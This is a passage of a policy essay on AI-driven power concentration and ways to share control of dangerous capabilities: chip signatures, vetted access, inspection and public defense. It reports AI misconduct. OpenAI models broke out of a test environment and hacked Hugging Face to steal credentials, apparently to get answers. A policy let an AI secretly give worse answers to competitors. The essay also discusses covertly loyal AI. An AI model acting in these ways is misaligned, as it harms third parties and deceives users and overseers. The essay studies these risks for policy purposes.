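The hypothesis requires only one superpower able to impose its plan on everyone else. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* expects there to be two, the United States and China, and argues that they would have to act early. Toner concluded from the falling cost of AI that restrictions can work only temporarily. The essay warns that as AI gets cheaper, policing will become more invasive the longer the two governments wait. It concludes that they should use their lead to stop anyone else from ever building a comparable system, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. Other people could still use AI after the authorities had restricted its dangerous uses. For example, a medical model could invent drugs for anyone but would not design a germ.

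A few companies already dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Whoever controlled those companies could deny chips to almost anyone. But this control would weaken as dangerous AI came to need fewer and older chips, which is why the essay's plan also depends on governments finding and stopping unauthorized projects.

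The essay gives two reasons why life under this monopoly might be tolerable. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, a few rulers with a mild wish to help could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of their wealth. And if some rulers wanted to get rid of everybody else, more generous rulers could threaten them with the same weapons. The essay compares this to North Korea, which deters the far stronger United States with nuclear weapons.

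### Must people be able to threaten their rulers?

The commenter who credited democracy to peasants with guns thinks North Korea proves the opposite. Its weapons protect the government from America, but its people have nothing comparable to use against the government. Many rulers would rather dominate people than help them, and comfort that depends on a ruler's goodwill may not last. Being useful to the powerful doesn't protect people either, since someone who mines diamonds can still be a slave. The commenter therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons as the only way for ordinary people to keep any political power.

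The author conceded having given too little thought to rulers who actively want bad outcomes, but disputed the historical argument. China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for another thousand years. Peasant revolts overthrew Chinese rulers more than once, and one led to the Ming dynasty, but none led to democracy. The author thinks democracy spread because the industrial revolution made ordinary people more economically valuable. In the author's view, the lesson of North Korea is that other countries should have kept it from getting nuclear weapons, and giving everyone a superintelligence would be like giving every North Korean a nuclear bomb. That would end the tyranny but leave everyone at the mercy of the cruelest and least rational people.

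The Chinese cases show that the ability to threaten a ruler isn't enough to produce democracy, but they don't show that it is unnecessary. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* calls military technology one standard explanation for the rise of democracies over the last tenth of recorded history. The economic explanation is also a poor argument for a monopoly. If people won the vote because their work was valuable, they could lose it once AI did that work. Both explanations suggest that ordinary people would be in a weak position if a few rulers controlled advanced AI, though they differ on whether weapons would help.

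### Orders that need few people

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody corrects it. Most explanations start with the people who carry out orders.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, most of whom would refuse orders they found too cruel. Amodei fears that AI would remove this check. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and software could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government. He worries most about China's government, and second most about democracies. He still wants to arm democracies with AI against autocracies, but compares them to an immune system, which the body needs but which may turn on it.

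Some protections in a democracy exist only because surveillance takes so much work. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to all the recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks democracies may need drone armies, but he mainly fears that there would be too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Amodei's company supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies, so it benefits from his support for military AI, though he also names AI companies among the actors to watch.

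AI could make coups easier by reducing the number of people a plot needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The plot then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways a small group might take power.

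Plotters might not need to control the army openly. Whoever trains an AI could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it only appeared to serve the government. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, argues that this would be easier to hide in a single national project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work.) Competing companies have the expertise to notice such a loyalty and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, whereas a single project could keep them for insiders. Forethought guesses that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the question is very uncertain.

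In an online comment, Felix Choussat notes that executives and engineers at companies like Google could ruin many of their users' lives by leaking private information, but very rarely do. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how rulers who control the courts and the police would behave, because executives and engineers who leak can lose their jobs, face lawsuits or go to prison.

### Theft from the center: WannaCry

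The US National Security Agency had a hacking tool, later known as EternalBlue, that used a flaw in Windows to take over computers. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. After it learned that someone might have stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The British health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The program checked a web address before doing any damage, and it largely stopped spreading when Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered that address. The American and British governments later blamed North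 Korea.

For years, secrecy had kept the number of holders small, but it also kept every Windows user exposed, because the agency could use the flaw only as long as Microsoft didn't know about it. A central guard that relies on offensive tools therefore has a reason to leave the people it protects undefended. Once the tool was public, anyone with an internet connection could get it. People who had installed the two-month-old patch were still safe from this method of attack, but there might be no comparable protection against a stolen germ.

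It is unclear whether one AI project would be easier to steal from than several. Forethought expects a single project to have better security, with fewer systems to guard and more help from the government, but also to attract more determined thieves. Suppose there are five projects, each with something equally dangerous to steal and an independent 5 percent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 23 percent, so a single project would be safer unless its own chance were more than four times as high as each of theirs. This favors centralization if the main worry is that dangerous AI will reach terrorists, who need only one copy.

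### Mistakes that reach everyone

A central authority can also do harm by being wrong. If every country follows the same rule, nobody can see how a different one would have worked. Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure", because a regime with a bad enough ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar argument about companies in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of firms decide who may work on the most capable systems. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that let the company's AI secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers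 protested, but Konwinski says the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

He argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The Anthropic case fits this well, since outsiders brought about the correction. But people can learn from a plane crash because nearly everyone survives to apply the lessons, and they could learn far less from a weapon whose first accident kills millions. His argument therefore strongly supports letting many people examine how AI works and what its makers decide, but gives weaker support to letting many people handle the most dangerous capabilities.

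Konwinski favors openness, but not without limits. He proposes that governments, philanthropists and companies pay for a research commons that would give independent scientists enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI. He admits the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes its scientists would explore ideas those companies overlook. He doesn't explain how it would keep a dangerous discovery from spreading.

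### Power that nobody can take back

Past tyrannies have ended when generals turned on the ruler, when workers and soldiers stopped cooperating, when a rival country pulled ahead, or when the ruler died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal machines could replace the generals, workers and soldiers. A country that leads in AI could keep extending its lead over rivals because AI helps build better AI. A ruler's values could outlast the ruler if they were built into the systems that run the country. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" for power that disempowers most people and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

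A small lead can become decisive if growth speeds up. Suppose two countries' economies follow the same path, with one a year ahead. At 3 percent growth a year, the leader's economy is only 3 percent larger, which is a minor advantage. If AI raised growth to 300 percent a year, the same one-year lead would make the leader's economy four times as large as the other country's.

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought (2026) considers whether the first AGI project could gain enough of an advantage to become a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought thinks this possibility makes it more desirable for several democracies to run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The democracies would also agree in advance to renegotiate the arrangement after a fixed number of years, as the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat did.

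An expiry date helps only if someone can enforce it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A partner that could still cut off the project's chips or electricity when the agreement expired would be better protection than a signed agreement alone. Predictions of permanent rule remain speculative because nobody has governed a country with AI of this kind. A government that seems unshakable may also have weaknesses its rulers can't see.

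### How many holders are safest?

As the number of holders grows, the danger from small attackers rises and the danger from rulers probably falls. In an illustrative model, as before, *N* holders who each have a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe create a misuse risk of about *N* × *p*, when that product is small. A sole holder has a yearly chance *c* of using the technology to dominate everyone else, and this risk might fall to *c*/*N* if *N* holders restrain one another.

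Adding one more holder raises the first risk by *p* and lowers the second by roughly *c*/*N*². The total risk is lowest when these changes are equal, at *N* = √(*c*/*p*). It is then 2√(*cp*). The table uses a *c* of 10 percent.

| Each holder's yearly chance of misuse | Safest number of holders | Total yearly risk at that number | Total yearly risk with one holder | Total yearly risk with 1,000 holders |
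|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 316 | 0.06% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 32 | 0.6% | 10% | About 10% |
| 1% | 3 | 6% | 11% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% | 20% | Almost 100% |

When *p* rises a hundredfold, the safest number of holders falls to a tenth, and the risk at that number rises tenfold. The safest number is therefore smaller for worse weapons, and even then the risk is higher. With a 1 percent chance of misuse, three holders are much safer than one or a thousand, but the risk is still 6 percent a year, which leaves only about an even chance of avoiding disaster for ten years.

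Here a "worse" weapon means one that is easier to misuse or more likely to cause a catastrophe when misused. The same weapon might also make it easier for a ruler to dominate everyone. If *c* and *p* both rise tenfold, the safest number of holders stays the same, but the total risk is ten times as high.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a mass killing and a dictatorship as equally bad. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be only a tenth as bad should use a *c* of 1 percent instead of 10 percent. With *p* at 1 percent, the safest number of holders then falls from three to one. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be ten times as bad as the killing should prefer ten holders.

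The term *c*/*N* is also a guess. If each extra holder restrained the others more strongly, so that the risk fell as *c*/*N*², the safest number in the table's second row would be about 13 instead of 32. Holders might also not restrain one another at all. Amodei warns that several powers with equally good AI could each oppress their own people while none could conquer the others. More holders of that kind would increase the risk of misuse without making anyone freer.

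The model treats *N* as something people can choose, but a single theft can turn three holders into thousands. It leaves out the help holders might give one another in stopping attacks, which made 10,000 holders safer than ten under the favorable assumptions considered earlier. It also gives every holder the same *p*, although three careful governments would be safer than three reckless ones.

Finally, the model counts only how many actors can use the technology on their own. A weapon that one president can fire and a weapon that needs the consent of ten governments both count as having one holder, but the second would be much harder to turn against the public.

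## Sharing control without copying the dangerous capability

A bank can fit its vault with two locks and give each key to a different manager. Neither can then open it alone. People can divide control over a dangerous technology in the same way, so that many of them have a say in its use, or benefit from it, without getting a copy they could use on their own.

Someone who can only withhold consent, inspect a data center or receive a finished software fix is not a holder of the dangerous capability. In the previous section's model, such people can help restrain a ruler without adding to the risk of misuse.

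Consent gives more protection if it expires. Suppose three organizations each keep part of the key to an encrypted AI model. Nobody can decrypt the model without all three parts, but anyone who keeps a decrypted copy can use it without further permission.

### Divided control: weekly signatures for AI chips

Buterin's *d/acc* suggests building a secure component into industrial AI hardware so that the hardware keeps running only if it receives digital signatures from three major international bodies every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies would have to approve all the hardware or none of it.

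Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because a government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own army. He would leave consumer devices out, and he expects the nuisance of going online for a weekly signature to discourage anyone from adding them later. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent in an emergency.

The chips run only while all the bodies consent, so any one body can stop them all. The scheme answers step 5 of the argument because it provides a way to stop the chips in an emergency without relying on a single guard. It does little about step 4, because while the chips are running, a terrorist with access could use them as freely as anyone else.

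Requiring two signatures instead of three would make needless stoppages less likely but dangerous use more likely. Suppose each body has a 10 percent chance of signing when the chips ought to stop, perhaps because someone has deceived or threatened its staff. Suppose also that in an ordinary week, each has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign because of a dispute or technical fault. In the table, the bodies' mistakes are assumed to be independent.

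| Signatures required | Chance that the chips keep running when they should stop | Chance of a needless stoppage in a given week | Chance of at least one needless stoppage in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

Requiring two signatures instead of three makes wrongful use 28 times as likely, but it cuts needless stoppages from about three every two years to one every 65 years. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a crisis in which the chips should stop, the three-signature rule is better only if failing to stop them would be more than about 5,700 times as bad as a needless week-long stoppage. A catastrophe that killed millions of people might be that bad, but a wave of ordinary cybercrime would not be.

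The three-signature rule also gives each body enormous bargaining power, since any one of them could refuse to sign until it got something it wanted. A hacker who kept one body offline for a week would stop the world's industrial AI.

Its advantage also shrinks if the bodies make the same mistakes. If there is a 5 percent chance that one powerful government pressures all three into signing during a crisis, the chance of wrongful use rises to about 5.1 percent with three signatures and 7.7 percent with two.

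Other designs would let the authorities stop only some chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which an executive council could remotely disable chips whose owners couldn't show they were following the rules. This would be far less disruptive than stopping every chip, but whoever controlled the council could use this power against a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends caution with any monitoring device that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve its use.

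### Vetted access: Glasswing and its alternatives

Vetted access means giving a dangerous capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

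A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would expand its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, more people than Glasswing admitted. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests and could examine compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear criteria and automated identity checks. However, OpenAI still writes the criteria, so its program is also centralized.

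In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had complained that leading models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Some important organizations were left out at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the American agency that helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not have Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency did. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also left out until June, according to CPO Magazine.

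In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants would be 0.1% of the total.

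Users of a vetted model can act alone until the company that provides it notices misuse. The company can block any user, and a government may be able to block all of them. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for every customer.

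Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen this method reveal only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them. A European hospital that depended on one of these models could have lost access overnight because of a dispute in Washington.

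Vetted access answers step 4 by limiting who can use the capability and monitoring what they do with it. Monitoring matters because people can become dangerous after they are approved. But vetted access doesn't answer step 1, since a few companies and governments still decide who gets access.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Vetting failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when a small group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location by combining this person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems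 were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, if 5,000 people have access and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 39 percent a year. With 100,000 people, a leak is almost certain. A program large enough for all the defenders who need it will therefore let some outsiders in.

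The Discord case is weak evidence for Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have the model. The group gained access to a model running on computers that others controlled, and nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic can cut off an intruder it discovers, but nobody can take back stolen weights.

### Giving out results instead of the model

Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers without direct access to Mythos 5 request scans of their software by the model. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the greatest risk comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model toward an attack. A customer who can only request a scan can't ask the model to write an attack.

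This service comes close to sharing the benefit without the capability, but attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own. However, anyone can download open-source software and submit it as their own, so the company still has to check who is asking and why.

By November, Anthropic was using three levels of access for the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted defenders and biologists could apply for Mythos 5.2, the general public could use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards limit risky work, and scanning customers received only results.

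### When the safeguards stopped the defender

In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face while taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. The models got out of their test environment, apparently to find the answers. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall compared them to a student who hacks into the teacher's laptop before an exam.

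The models uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers run their commands. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI later confirmed that its models were responsible. It found that an unreleased research model had carried out most of the intrusion, and that training may have accidentally encouraged some of this behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

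According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

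Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an asymmetry in which no usage policy restrained the attacker, while safeguards blocked the defender. It says this isn't an argument against safeguards, and advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. Vetted access might also have solved the problem, but only for a company that had enrolled in advance and whose provider was still willing and allowed to serve it.

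The incident is good evidence that defenders need some open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they need the most dangerous ones. Explaining an attack from its records takes less skill than inventing one. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it did badly on the British and American tests of browser attacks.

### Shared inspection: counting what people can't copy

Inspectors can tell when nuclear material is missing by measuring how much a plant has. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, so it should have 110. If inspectors find only 102, enough for about one bomb is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who counted models would find nothing missing.

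Most plans for inspecting AI track chips, which are hard to make and come from a few suppliers. Inspectors could then watch for the training of new models, which takes many chips. They would be much less likely to catch someone misusing a finished model, which can run on far fewer.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could probably track new chips and monitor known data centers. Finding hidden data centers is the hardest part, and it gets harder as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

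The table shows why small sites are hard to find. It gives their size as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of the site | Power use | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large water-based cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

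In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. A site could be hundreds of times larger than that threshold and still be hard to find from space. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but an owner who hides a site will make the search harder for everyone.

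Baker and colleagues propose using six methods together: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If each method independently had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six together would miss less than 2 percent of violations. The three methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but under the same assumption, those three without the others would miss 12.5 percent. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

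Inspection also exposes secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, partly because inspectors could spy, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI makes this problem worse. An inspector who checks how a data center uses its chips may learn how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could expand its military computing. Better AI would help inspectors catch cheaters, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records.

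### How far hardware verification has come

Companies are building early versions of the tools. Lucid Computing's software can report whether a chip is running a particular model or training a new one, while revealing little else. Amodo Design repeats parts of a computation to check that a data center did what its owner declared. Neither can find a hidden site, and the American government doesn't consider such tools ready for a treaty, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* (2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up this work now, so that agreements between rivals are possible if they become necessary.

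A more modest American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated one method on H100s, but that the bill was still a proposal in May 2026. Opponents fear that it would require companies to build in kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill forbids them, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them.

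The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that location checks would work on a large scale and warns that security mechanisms in chips could give hackers a new way in. It cites the Clipper chip, a government-backed encryption device from the 1990s that officials repeatedly called secure before a researcher found a serious flaw in it.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed making chips that can run existing AI models but can't practically train new ones. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips suitable for training. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by some of these researchers, concedes that a small model trained on one computer may be undetectable. But they think training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide.

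Under this plan, many people could use AI while almost nobody could build a more powerful one. The chips could also be limited to approved models, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Whoever approved the models would have great power over what everyone else could do.

Inspection gives others a warning but doesn't stop anyone from acting alone, so they have to decide how to respond. It can reduce the fear in step 4, because a government that trusts the inspections has less reason to assume the worst about a rival. It also offers an alternative to the single guard in step 5. Inspection fails if a site stays hidden or nobody responds to a violation.

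So far there is no binding agreement to inspect. In the fall of 2026, six large American technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that says each company "should" adopt controls and audits. The accord has no legal force, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

### Defense as a public good

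Some people argue that better AI opens a "dual-use gap". It helps both attackers and defenders, but these effects don't cancel out because they reach different people. Suppose AI makes attackers and a bank's security team five times as productive, but a school has no security team. If break-ins rise in proportion to attackers' productivity and fall in proportion to defenders', the bank will have as many break-ins as before, while the school will have five times as many.

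By this argument, many defenders can end up worse off even when defenders gain on average. It doesn't follow that the school needs its own hacking-capable model. The school mostly needs someone to keep its computers updated, and a government or charity could pay for that.

Organizations that decide for themselves how much to spend on security often spend too little. Suppose securing a small water company costs $20,000 a year and prevents expected losses of $10,000 to the company and $50,000 to its customers. The company saves money by doing nothing, although it and its customers together would gain $40,000 from the security.

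In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls on the US government to give small utilities, schools and local governments tested defensive tools, instructions and technical support. Shadowserver (2026), a security organization, has started a project in Ukraine and nearby countries for essential public services that can't afford good protection.

AI companies also pay for some of this work. OpenAI has offered free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Since maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to fix, paying for repairs may help more than paying for further searches. The same approach works outside software. For example, a government could buy respirators for essential workers without giving anyone a new weapon.

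Someone still has to choose which defenses to pay for. Buterin supports one method, quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool of money to reward projects that many people give to. A project's share depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so 100 gifts of $1 count 100 times as much as one gift of $100. Critics say this becomes a popularity contest, and software that works unseen inside other programs may get nothing.

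Buterin's newer method, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models answer the many questions the jurors have no time for, and the system gives the most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors' own. This could direct money to obscure but important software, provided the jurors can judge technical work.

People who receive free defenses can protect themselves without anyone's permission and gain little or no power to attack, which answers step 2. But a funder can stop paying, and recipients may not install what they get. Nouri also warns that defensive AI deep inside a power grid would need strong protection of its own. A free security service that controls thousands of organizations' computers could fail everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's commercial software did.

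### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who can act alone | Who can block | Step it mainly answers | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided control, with 3 of 3 signatures | Nobody can keep the chips running alone | Any one of the three bodies | 5 | One body stops everything, or one government pressures all three |
| Vetted access | The company, and approved users until it notices misuse | The company or its government | 4 | Outsiders get in, or defenders are left out |
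| Shared inspection | Each government, at the risk of discovery | Nobody directly, but others can respond | 4 and 5 | Sites stay hidden, or nobody responds |
| Defense as a public good | Anyone, but only to protect themselves | A funder can stop paying | 2 | Help arrives late, or people don't use it |

Divided control, vetted access and shared inspection work only while the dangerous capability stays on computers that someone can lock or watch. They therefore mainly gain time, like the temporary restrictions Toner supports. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview's hacking skill in about two months.
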